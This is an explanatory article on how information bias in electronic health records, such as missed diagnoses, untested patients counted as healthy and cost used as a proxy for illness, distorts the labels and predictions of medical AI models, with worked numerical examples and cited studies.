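# Information bias in electronic health record data used to develop medical AI

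## Information bias and how a health record becomes training data

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record that a clinic, hospital or health system keeps of a patient's care, including diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, vital signs and clinicians' notes. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of American hospitals and 91% of American physicians had adopted certified systems in 2024, up from 9% and 17% in 2008. Clinicians write these records to treat patients and to bill for the treatment. Developers of medical AI reuse them to train models that predict disease, death or the need for care.

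Information bias is systematic error that arises because recorded facts about people differ from the true ones. For example, a patient who has diabetes may have no diagnosis of it in their record. Because the error is systematic, collecting more data from the same source will not remove it.

Each example in a training set consists of inputs and a label. The inputs are the facts that the model receives about a patient, such as age, weight and past diagnoses. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which may not match the true outcome.

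### From patient to training example

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes without knowing it, and a health system wants a model that finds people like her. Several things have to happen before she can appear in the model's training data as a case of diabetes, and each can fail.

First, a patient has to feel ill and seek care. Type 2 diabetes can develop for years with few symptoms, and tiredness and thirst are easy to blame on a job or a hot summer. Even people who suspect a problem may not see a doctor. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) examined 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research program that links surveys to health records. In the previous year, 42.9% had trouble affording care and 34.6% delayed it. Their reasons included out-of-pocket costs, nervousness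 and being unable to take time off work.

Suppose she does see a doctor, about a sore knee. Clinicians commonly test for diabetes with hemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months; a result of 6.5% or more points to diabetes. Whether the clinician orders the test depends on her age, her weight, the symptoms she reports, her insurance coverage and the clinic's habits. When clinicians test some groups of patients less often than others, those groups' true outcomes go unrecorded more often, a problem researchers call disparate censorship. The existence of a test result is also a clue, since clinicians tend to test people they suspect of being ill, an effect called informative presence.

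Suppose a patient's hemoglobin A1c result is 6.8%, which is in the diabetes range. The clinician may enter a diabetes code from the International Classification of Diseases, which American providers use for billing. Or the clinician may mention the result only in a free-text note, or wait for a second test that the patient never takes. A record can also contain a diabetes code for a patient who doesn't have the disease, because a clinician entered the code to justify ordering the test and it stayed in the record after the result came back normal.

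The next step is data extraction. Developers usually work from a research copy of one health system's records, which can miss care that patients receive elsewhere. *Out-of-system Care and Recording of Patient Characteristics Critical for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2018) linked the records of patients aged 65 and over in two US provider networks to their Medicare insurance claims, and found that a single EHR system captured only 16% to 27% of the patients' encounters with health care. According to *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, by Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, a task force of that program likewise concluded in 2020 that the records from recruiting institutions very probably lacked a significant portion of participants' care.

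The developer then applies a phenotype rule, which sets out the codes, drugs and test results that make a record count as a case of a disease. A rule for diabetes might require two diabetes codes on different days, or one code and a prescription for a diabetes drug. If the woman has one code at her local clinic and another at a hospital across town, neither system's data satisfy the rule. Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018) warned of this failure in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, and noted that poorer patients, immigrants and people with psychosocial problems are more likely to receive care at several institutions. Rules also differ in which patients they cover. *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates* compared two similar rules on health data from Indiana. One covered people with at least one clinical encounter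 in a two-year period, and the other people aged 18 to 44 with an encounter in the previous three years.

The last step is to assign the label. The rule finds no diabetes in the woman's record, so she receives a 0, the same value as a patient whose blood sugar a doctor checked last month and found normal. Missing information can also make a model's inputs wrong. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, give the example of a model that ranks emergency patients for beds partly by their past diagnoses. A patient who has had heart failure may have the diagnosis code in a different hospital's system. The model then receives the same inputs for that patient as for one who has never had heart failure, and it assigns too low a risk.

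Timing adds a complication for models that predict new disease. For their own diabetes model, Zink and colleagues took 52,046 participants with no diabetes on record at a starting date and labeled those who acquired a diabetes record in the next two years as new cases. Someone like the 52-year-old woman would enter such a dataset as free of diabetes, although she already had it. She would be labeled as a new case if a doctor tested her in month eight, and as healthy if nobody tested her in those two years.

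Each step lets only some of the true cases through. The share that survives to the end is the recording sensitivity: the share of true cases that the record marks as cases. For a rule that relies on diagnosis codes, and among diabetic patients who are in the data at all,

$$\text{recording sensitivity} = P(\text{tested}) \times P(\text{coded} \mid \text{tested}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{coded}) \times P(\text{meets rule} \mid \text{extracted}).$$

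With invented chances of 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 at the four steps, the product is 0.58, so the data miss 42% of cases. For a second group of patients whose chances are ten percentage points lower at every step, the product is 0.36, so the data miss 64%. The losses add up to this much even though no single step looks alarming in either group.

### Selection bias and information bias

The formula leaves out people who never see a doctor, because they have no row in the data. Their absence causes selection bias, which is systematic error that arises when the people in the data differ from the people the model is for. The woman of 52 contributes to selection bias if she stays at home. If she sees a doctor about her knee and leaves without a blood test, she has a row with a wrong label, which is information bias.

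Research by the U.S. Census Bureau and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill illustrates selection bias in health records. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts* (December 3, 2026), the records leave out people who did not seek care (more men than women), people who could not get it, such as the uninsured, and healthy people who did not need it. The project links health records to restricted census data, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Partnership* page, which also lists the study most likely behind the announcement, *How Representative Are Electronic Health Records?* (2026) by Victoria Udalova and colleagues. Leaving out healthy people makes a population look sicker than it is, while leaving out sick people without insurance makes it look healthier, so the net effect on data about a given disease is hard to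 predict.

A dataset can be representative in one respect but not in another. *Caring for Communities* (Powers, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared 2.1 million patients of UNC Health, North Carolina's state-owned health system, with the state's population. The racial makeup was similar. Among people with a usable race entry, 23.7% of patients were Black, compared with 22.7% of residents. But 56.1% of patients lived in neighborhoods in either the most or the least deprived quarter, compared with 47.6% of residents. Age often differs more. *Deploying the REACHnet Multi-State EHR-Based Network for Disease Surveillance (MENDS) node* describes Texas data in which people aged 65 and over made up 27.2% of patients but 17.9% of the census population, while those aged 18 to 44 made up 42.1% of patients but 50.2% of the census population.

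The direction of the error depends on how people get into the records. In Britain, people register with a general practice and stay on its list between illnesses. Wilk compared such records with the census and found that the records overcounted males by 7.9% and females by 2.7%. Counting only people with a recent visit gave a figure 11.6% below the census.

A developer who knows the makeup of the target population can correct part of this by weighting patients. In the Texas data, each patient aged 18 to 44 would count as 50.2/42.1, or about 1.19 patients, and each patient aged 65 and over as about 0.66. This works to the extent that people in care resemble people of the same age who are not in care. Weighting does not correct wrong labels, so a 40-year-old with undiagnosed diabetes would count as 1.19 people without the disease.

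### Kinds of error in the record

Misclassification means recording a category wrongly, whether a diagnosis, a smoking status or a basic demographic fact. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million patients to census data to study where entries for race and ethnicity disagreed or were absent. For a yes-or-no category, two numbers describe the error. Recording sensitivity is the share of true cases that the record marks as cases, and recording specificity is the share of true non-cases that it marks as non-cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes. If the record marks 58 of those 100 as diabetic, recording sensitivity is 58%. If it also marks 9 of the other 900 as diabetic, recording specificity is 891/900, or 99%.

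Measurement error is the difference between a recorded numerical value and the true value. A clinic that weighs patients in their coats and shoes might record 82 kilograms for someone who weighs 80.

Either kind of error can be differential or non-differential. An error is differential if its size or direction varies between groups of patients or depends on the outcome, and non-differential if it is the same for everyone. If the clinic weighs every patient in a coat, the error is roughly non-differential. If nurses weigh patients who can stand and estimate the weight of those who are too ill to, the error is differential, because the sickest patients have the least accurate weights.

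The All of Us data show differential error in diagnoses. Zink and colleagues compared the conditions that participants reported in a survey with those in their EHRs. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often among people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Hypertension was missing for 47% of them, against 41% of people with standard care, and depression for 64% against 60%. The comparison treats self-reports as correct, which they sometimes are not. The gap between the groups was also small compared with how often diagnoses were missing in both. Once the researchers controlled for the condition, poorer access lowered the chance of a matching diagnosis by only about 1%, or 2% when they looked at the past year alone.

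Two standard measures of a model's performance are AUC and calibration. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The diabetes model's AUC was 0.754, so it ranked about three in four pairs correctly, and its AUC did not differ significantly between the access groups. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about 10 of them develop the disease. Developers usually compute both measures against recorded labels, so a model can score well on both and still predict patients' actual health poorly.

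Although the AUCs were equal, the model caught a smaller share of cases among people who had trouble getting care. At the cutoff that Zink and colleagues chose for flagging patients as high-risk, it caught 66.4% of recorded new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those with cost problems and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. Adding self-reported conditions to the inputs raised the figure for people with cost problems to 69.4%, which is consistent with gaps in the record being part of the cause. The sizes of these differences are uncertain, however, because new diabetes occurred in only 0.6% of the sample, or about 310 people. If a third of them had delayed care, ordinary sampling error on that group's 57.0% would be around nine or ten percentage points either way, far more than the 0.7 points in the published interval. The researchers also could not check the labels,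 so these percentages exclude cases that no doctor had diagnosed.

### Three kinds of missing data

Many entries in a health record are missing rather than wrong. Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, because the remedy depends on the cause.

Values are missing completely at random when every patient's value has the same chance of being blank. A laboratory machine breaking down and spoiling one day's A1c samples comes close to this, provided that day's patients are similar to those on other days. Such a loss shrinks the dataset without biasing it.

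The confusing term "missing at random" means that the chance that a value is missing depends only on information in the record. Suppose a clinic orders an A1c test for everyone over 45, and for younger patients only above a certain body mass index. Younger, thinner patients will mostly lack a result. But the record includes age and body mass index, so among patients who are alike in both, those with a result can represent those without one.

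Values are missing not at random when the chance of a blank depends on the unseen value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. This happened in the North Carolina data. The research copy that Powers and colleagues used had room for five racial categories, and the conversion left the field empty when a patient's record gave any other race. In all, 14.4% of patients had no race value. The researchers knew how the conversion worked, but usually nobody knows how the blanks arose. Nobody can tell from the observed data alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, because the answer depends on the missing values.

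### An early statement of the problem for machine learning

Epidemiologists knew about these errors long before anyone trained a neural network on health records. Gianfrancesco and colleagues discussed them in the context of machine learning in a 2018 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They noted that machine learning tends to let the algorithm choose the important variables, while older methods relied on a person to specify them. They wrote that the effects of misclassification and measurement error were relatively well studied in regression models but needed further assessment in machine learning. They grouped the dangers as missing data and unidentified patients, small samples of some groups, and misclassification or measurement error. They also cited a 2017 review in which only 54% of studies that built prediction models from EHRs had accounted for missing data.

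The article also made three conjectures about who is affected, and researchers have since tested all of them. The first is that patients of low socioeconomic status may be more likely to attend teaching clinics, where data entry or clinical reasoning may be less accurate or systematically different. The second is that patients with lower health literacy may be unable to use patient portals, the websites and apps where patients read their records and fill in forms. The third is that patient-reported outcome measures, the standard questionnaires in which patients rate their own symptoms, function or quality of life, come mostly from people who are richer, younger and white.

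All three claims were plausible, but the article offered little evidence for them. It analyzed no data, and it gave one citation for the claim about teaching clinics and none for the other two. The claim about clinics also combines two ideas that need separate tests, because a clinic can document differently from its neighbors without documenting less accurately.

Later reviews covered more biases and classified them differently. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021), in *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*, wrote for epidemiologists and focused on whether records represent the target population and whether researchers can obtain and interpret the data. Cross and colleagues sorted biases by the stage at which they enter, from training data through model development and clinical use to publication. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias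 in Electronic Health Records*, sorted 116 empirical studies into six groups by the origin of the bias: clinical trials, missing or poorly labeled data, clinicians' implicit bias, referral and admission, disparities in diagnosis or risk, and devices and algorithms. They found that researchers in medicine, computer science and social science use different names for the same bias and sometimes use one name for different biases.

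They rejected 45 of the 212 articles they read in full because those articles showed a difference between groups of patients without showing that bias caused it. For example, one group can have a higher rate of recorded diabetes because diabetes is more common in that group or because its members have more blood tests.

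## Misclassified outcomes and what a model learns from them

A model trained on recorded labels estimates the chance that a patient's record shows the disease, which can be far from the chance that the patient has it.

### The label-noise formula

Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, and write Se for recording sensitivity and Sp for recording specificity. A record can mark a patient as a case in two ways. Either the patient has the disease and the record catches it, which has probability Se × P(true case | x), or the patient does not have it and the record is wrong, which has probability (1 − Sp) × (1 − P(true case | x)). Adding these and collecting terms gives

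$$P(\text{recorded case} \mid x) = (1 - Sp) + (Se + Sp - 1) \times P(\text{true case} \mid x).$$

A model with enough data and flexibility to match the frequencies in its training set predicts the left-hand side. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a general version in which the error rates can differ from patient to patient. They assume that Se and Sp sum to more than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, sick and healthy people are equally likely to be recorded as cases, so the label carries no information about the disease.

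False positives keep every prediction at or above 1 − the specificity of the recorded outcome, so patients with almost no risk get predictions that are too high. Missed cases make predictions rise more slowly with true risk, so high-risk patients get predictions that are too low. Someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true prevalence from the recorded prevalence.

Suppose two groups of patients each have a true prevalence of 20% and a recording specificity of 0.98. Recording sensitivity is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The recorded prevalence is then 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.20, or 19.6%, in group A, and 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.20, or 13.6%, in group B. Suppose also that both groups have the same mix of low-, medium- and high-risk patients, and that the model can tell the groups apart. It makes these predictions:

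| True risk | Patients per 1,000 | Predicted risk in group A | Predicted risk in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 300 | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 200 | 46.0% | 31.0% |
| Average: 20% | 1,000 | 19.6% | 13.6% |

If a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, it treats 500 of every 1,000 patients in group A and reaches 175 of the 200 true cases. In group B it treats 200 of every 1,000 patients and reaches 100 of the 200 true cases. A patient in group A crosses the cutoff at a true risk of about 20%, and a patient in group B at about 31%.

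The predictions match the recorded frequencies exactly in both groups, so a calibration check against the recorded labels would show no error. Anyone comparing the averages would conclude that group B is healthier.

The gap arises only if the inputs contain some information about group. If they contain none and the groups are of equal size, the model averages over the two groups and predicts a risk of about 20% for a patient whose true risk is 25%, whichever group the patient belongs to. Deleting the field that names the group seldom removes all of that information, because addresses, insurance types and numbers of visits often differ between groups too.

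### When the ranking of patients survives

If Se and Sp are the same for everyone and sum to more than 1, the formula is a straight line with an upward slope, so patients with higher true risk always get higher predictions. The ranking is therefore correct, but the predictions are miscalibrated. A clinic could still use them to choose its 100 highest-risk patients to telephone, but they are not good enough for a rule that treats everyone above a fixed risk. Menon and colleagues showed that when errors are equally likely in both directions, 50% is the only cutoff that selects the same patients on predicted risk as on true risk. If a tenth of labels flip at random, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 18%, and many medical decisions depend on risks of about that size.

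Misclassification lowers the measured AUC even where the model's ranking of patients is intact, because some recorded non-cases are really cases and some recorded cases are not. In the example, the true AUC is 0.78 within each group, but the AUC computed from recorded labels is 0.75 in group A and 0.72 in group B.

Models can perform well despite many label errors under favorable conditions. Menon and colleagues flipped labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, most often on the ambiguous ones. A simple linear model's accuracy on correctly labeled test images was 94% when 30% of the training labels were wrong, and 69% when 45% were wrong. But sixes and sevens were equally likely to be mislabeled, and the classification cutoff was the midpoint. Disease labels tend to have far more false negatives than false positives, and the false negatives are unevenly distributed.

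Differences in Se between groups distort the ranking of patients as well as the calibration. In the example, a patient in group B with a true risk of 35% gets a prediction of 22.3%, while a patient in group A with a true risk of 25% gets 24.0%. A program that allocated its last place by predicted risk would give it to the patient in group A, who has the lower true risk.

A model can also rank patients within a group in the wrong order if Se varies with x. Suppose Sp is 0.98 for two patients. One comes in every month and has a true risk of 20%, and records capture 90% of cases among people like her. The other comes in every few years and has a true risk of 30%, but records capture only half of the cases among people like him. The model predicts 19.6% for the first patient and 16.4% for the second, reversing their true order. If Sp is constant and Se rises with true risk, perhaps because clinicians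 catch obvious disease and overlook mild disease, the order is preserved. Menon and colleagues proved that it is also preserved for a broader class of errors that are most common among borderline patients.

### How developers build labels

Developers can rarely pay someone to read every patient's chart, so they rely on phenotype rules. Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, spelled out a phenotype rule for diabetes and applied it to 454,612 patients aged 18 to 44 at NYU Langone Health in New York. A patient counted as diabetic if the record contained any of the following:

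- diabetes diagnoses at two or more encounters;
- one such diagnosis and at least two hemoglobin A1c results of 6.5% or more;
- a prescription for a diabetes drug other than metformin or acarbose.

Everyone else counted as not diabetic.

Each requirement in such a rule reduces one kind of error but increases another. Requiring a second diagnosis screens out codes entered only to justify a test, but it misses diabetic patients whose care is split between hospitals. Leaving metformin out of the qualifying drugs raises specificity, because doctors also prescribe it for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. But a patient with one diabetes code and one high A1c result whose only diabetes drug is metformin then counts as healthy, as does a patient with two high results and no code.

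Other rules apply a cutoff to a test result alone. A cutoff of 6.5% gives opposite labels to results of 6.4% and 6.5%, even though two samples from the same person can differ by that much.

Errors in these labels can create associations that a model then learns. In the New York records, the adjusted odds of diabetes were 3.01 times as high among patients with asthma as among those without it. In a national telephone survey of people of the same age who had a regular doctor, the figure was 1.23. Patients the rule labeled diabetic averaged 45 encounters, compared with 14 for the rest. Recording asthma also requires visits, so people who came often had more chances to get both labels. The survey relied on self-reports and covered the whole country, so recording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model trained on these labels would probably treat asthma as a much stronger sign of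 diabetes than it is.

### How accurate the labels are

Researchers usually measure a rule's accuracy by chart review, in which a clinician or trained reviewer reads the full record, including free-text notes, and decides whether the patient has the disease. This is slow, so reviewers read only a sample. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* describes a study of bipolar disorder in which reviewers read about 200 of roughly 50,000 records.

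*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on coded diagnoses. It covers 280 studies that compared diagnosis codes with a better source, which was chart review in just over half of them. The middle half of the sensitivities ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%, and the middle half of the specificities from 90.0% to 99.6%. Codes for cancers had comparatively high sensitivities, mostly between 70.4% and 99.9%. For endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases, the category that includes diabetes, the range was 18.4% to 93.6%, though from only seven studies.

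These figures describe codes alone, since the review excluded rules that combine codes from different disease categories. The reviewers judged the reference standard to be at high risk of bias in 44.6% of the studies. Some of the spread may come from how hospitals use the data. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, note that staff generally document data more carefully when the data are also used in national quality-of-care reports.

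When a disease is rare, most recorded cases can be false even if specificity is high. If 1% of patients have a disease and their records identify it with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, only about 31% of the recorded cases are real.

Many validation studies never measure sensitivity. They check a sample of recorded cases and report the positive predictive value, which is the share of recorded cases that are true cases. Finding the missed cases would mean reading many charts of people with no sign of the disease. *When algorithms infer gender* reviewed 20 studies of rules for identifying transgender and gender-diverse patients in health records and found that 11 reported only the positive predictive value. In *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia*, reviewers confirmed 94 of 100 coded dementia diagnoses, which is a high positive predictive value but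 does not show how many people with dementia had no code. In the two-group example, the positive predictive value is 92% in group A and 88% in group B. A review of 100 recorded cases from each group would probably not detect that difference, even though the records miss 10% of cases in one group and 40% in the other.

Kistler, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment*, did look for missed cases. They sampled 525 patients aged 65 and over from 59 primary care clinics in North Carolina, and trained staff reviewed the charts for dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The algorithm, which used 114 diagnosis codes plus dementia drugs, found 27 of the 45 patients with impairment and wrongly flagged 9 others. Its sensitivity was 60.0% and its specificity was 98.1%, almost exactly the values assumed for group B.

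Kistler and colleagues reported that the rule performed equally well across subgroups, but 45 cases are too few to establish this. Even the overall sensitivity is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. If impairment was as common among the 79 Black patients as in the whole sample, only about seven of them had it. Chart review also cannot find impairment that nobody noticed or wrote down, so the true sensitivity is probably below 60%.

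A reference from outside the health system avoids that blind spot. Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*, linked Medicare claims, which carry the same kind of diagnosis codes, to a national survey that tests older people's memory and thinking. Among 7,901 respondents, the codes had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%. Sensitivity was 52% in traditional Medicare and 46% in the privately run Medicare Advantage plans. It ranged from 36% on the Pacific coast to 60% in the East South Central states, though this regional variation fell just short of statistical significance. If 12% of people in both regions had dementia and specificity was 97% in both, 7.0% of people on the Pacific coast would have a dementia code, compared with 9.8% in the East South Central states.

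The people whose dementia the codes missed were younger and healthier than those whose dementia was coded. Women were more likely to be among the missed cases, and people with more than a high school education were less likely. Gianattasio and colleagues found no difference by race or ethnicity in missed cases, contrary to several earlier studies. Their reference also has errors, because the survey includes no formal diagnosis and an algorithm estimates who has dementia from the test scores and other answers.

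Labels for less clearly defined conditions can be much worse. In *Identifying Pediatric Long COVID*, a rule for long COVID identified 156 of the 239 cases that clinicians had found from charts, and correctly ruled out 250 of 412 non-cases. With a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 61%, the slope in the label-noise formula is only 0.26. A model trained on these labels would predict a risk of 42% for a child whose true risk is 10%, and 52% for a child whose true risk is 50%.

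*Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* tested four rules for detecting food insecurity, housing instability, transportation barriers and legal problems. None of the rules found more than 16% of the people who had the problem it was meant to detect. The rules for food insecurity and legal problems missed a larger share of cases among Hispanic participants. When more of a group's cases are missed, a model trained on the data predicts lower risks for that group.

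### When the label measures something else

An accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a target, which is what a system is said to predict, from a proxy, a measurable variable that stands in for it.

The best-known medical example is a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm at one hospital, where a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program and a score above the 55th prompted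 the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, excluding race. It predicted costs well, and at the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But patients with the same score were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

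The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other obstacles to care, including transportation, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by clinicians. When one group receives less care for the same illness, an accurate prediction of cost underestimates how sick that group is.

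To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The results for the top 3% of patients by score were as follows:

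| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the predicted outcome nearly doubled the Black share but captured about a quarter less of the spending. Doctors' judgment had made much less difference. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that randomly picked patients with similar scores.

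The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on data from 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, so it has the same weaknesses as any coded label. If clinicians miss more disease in Black patients, the count understates their need, and the real gap was wider than the study reported. The researchers partly guarded against this by comparing test results. At equal scores, Black patients' hemoglobin A1c was 0.6 percentage points higher and their systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher.

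### Choosing a proxy

Researchers have since studied how to detect a bad proxy and limit its effects. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed that when a model's label is a proxy, adding inputs can make the model worse at predicting the true outcome. They advise leaving out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their example comes from criminal justice, but distance from a hospital could have this effect in a model that predicts cost as a proxy for illness. People who live far away may be slightly sicker but cost less, so including distance would lower their scores when it should raise them.

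*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test based on the idea from psychology that a measure of one thing should be distinguishable from measures of other things. If an algorithm fails the test, there is a problem with how its developers framed the task, regardless of its results on fairness measures.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, includes a test of whether a model's scores rank patients by clinical need. The measure of need must not derive from the training label, must come from outside the data that feed the model, and must be one that a clinician can defend as tracking need rather than use of services. An evaluator therefore cannot use cost to check a model trained to predict cost. A count of coded conditions is doubtful if the model's inputs include the same codes, but a separate clinical assessment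 could qualify. If the result changes with the measure chosen, the framework calls for obtaining an independent measure of need instead of automatically halting deployment.

One reply is that some proxy is unavoidable because, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged, health has many dimensions and no single correct measure. They called the manufacturer's choice of cost as the proxy reasonable, since care-management programs exist partly to save money. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also treats measurement bias as inevitable, and as most troubling when it skews labels against a vulnerable group.

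The reply is right, but some proxies are still better than others, depending on the decision. An insurer setting next year's prices needs to know next year's spending, so cost is the target itself. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that the same prediction may be a poor basis for choosing who should receive additional care. Avoidable hospital costs are a closer match for a program meant to prevent emergencies, and the number of active conditions is a closer match for one that manages long-term illness.

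None of these labels measures how much the program would help a given patient. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But a patient with advanced disease that extra nursing can't change may score high on cost, emergencies and chronic conditions, while a less ill patient who keeps missing insulin doses might gain more. Predicting benefit requires evidence on how similar patients fare with and without the program, and each patient's record shows only one of those outcomes.

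## When a missing outcome is counted as no disease

Many diseases enter a health record only if a clinician orders a test for them. Developers who train models on these records usually label untested patients "negative", the same label they give to patients whose test found nothing. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, found this convention in models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and in models that predict infections caught in hospital.

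Counting a missing outcome as no disease has practical advantages. It spares developers from reviewing patients' charts. Some disease definitions also require a test, so an untested patient cannot meet them. Several definitions of sepsis, for instance, depend on a blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow microbes from the patient's blood. A developer who kept only tested patients might also discard most of the data and produce a model that works only for people whom clinicians already suspect of being ill.

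Counting a missing outcome as no disease is right for most patients, since most people who never had a blood culture had no bloodstream infection. It does harm when there are many exceptions or when they are more common in some groups than in others. Adebamowo and colleagues want journal reviewers to ask whether a negative label could mean that the patient was never tested, rather than that the patient had no disease.

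### Recorded risk and the chance of a test

Chang and colleagues set out the problem as a causal model. Let x stand for a patient's inputs and a for the patient's group, such as race, sex or hospital. Let y be 1 if the patient has the disease and t be 1 if a clinician tests for it. Clinicians decide whom to test from both x and a. The model treats tests as perfectly accurate, so the recorded label ỹ is

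$$\tilde{y} = y \times t.$$

The model also assumes that x contains every direct cause of the disease. Among patients with the same inputs and group, those whom clinicians test are then no sicker than the others, and

$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x, a) = P(y=1 \mid x, a) \times P(t=1 \mid x, a).$$

Recorded risk is true risk multiplied by the probability of being tested. This is the label-noise formula with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity equal to that probability.

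Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and clinicians test 80% of group A and 50% of group B. If untested patients are counted as disease-free, the recorded risks are 8% and 5%. If the hospital then used a model trained on these labels to test only patients with a predicted risk above 6%, it would test all of group A and nobody in group B, so the next training set would contain no cases from group B.

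Dropping the unlabeled patients does not remove this feedback. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied models that determine whose outcomes are observed and are then retrained only on those outcomes. They proved that one round of retraining can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete labels would give, even if the population never changes.

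The multiplication holds only if, among patients with the same inputs, clinicians test the sick and the healthy equally often. But clinicians also notice signs that the data omit, such as slurred speech, and use them to decide whom to test. If they test half of group B and that half includes 90 of the 100 people who are ill, the recorded risk is 9% instead of 5%. A low testing rate is therefore weak evidence that many cases were missed.

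### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Chang and colleagues distinguish two conditions. Disparate censorship means that the overall testing rates of two groups differ. Undertesting compares patients who have the same risk r. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

$$\int \max\big(0,\; P_0(t=1 \mid r) - P_1(t=1 \mid r)\big)\, dr > 0,$$

where the subscript marks the group. In words, there is some range of risk in which clinicians test group 1 less often.

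A group's overall testing rate does not show whether it is undertested, meaning tested less often than other groups at the same level of risk. If clinicians test 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients in every group, a healthier group will have a lower testing rate without being undertested. A sicker group can be undertested even if its overall rate equals that of other groups. Undertesting causes wrong labels only when it misses cases, because an untested patient without the disease is still labeled correctly.

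The paper then examines when these conditions make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. It measures accuracy with the AUC within each group and a cross-group AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case from one group above a randomly chosen non-case from the other. Both measures use the true outcomes.

If the groups have identical inputs and the same inputs imply the same risk in each, even severe undertesting causes no gap between them, because the model has no input that distinguishes the groups. In the example above, with groups of equal size, it would predict 6.5% for everyone, underestimating both groups' risk by the same amount. Chang and colleagues consider this setting unlikely in practice.

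In the next setting, the distribution of inputs differs between groups, so one might have more high blood pressure, but the same inputs still imply the same risk regardless of group. The paper assumes that clinicians test everyone above a risk threshold, which may differ by group, plus a few others at random. The gap disappears if the group with the lower average risk faces the stricter threshold. It can appear if the higher-risk group faces the stricter threshold, because that group has most of the cases and more of them go untested.

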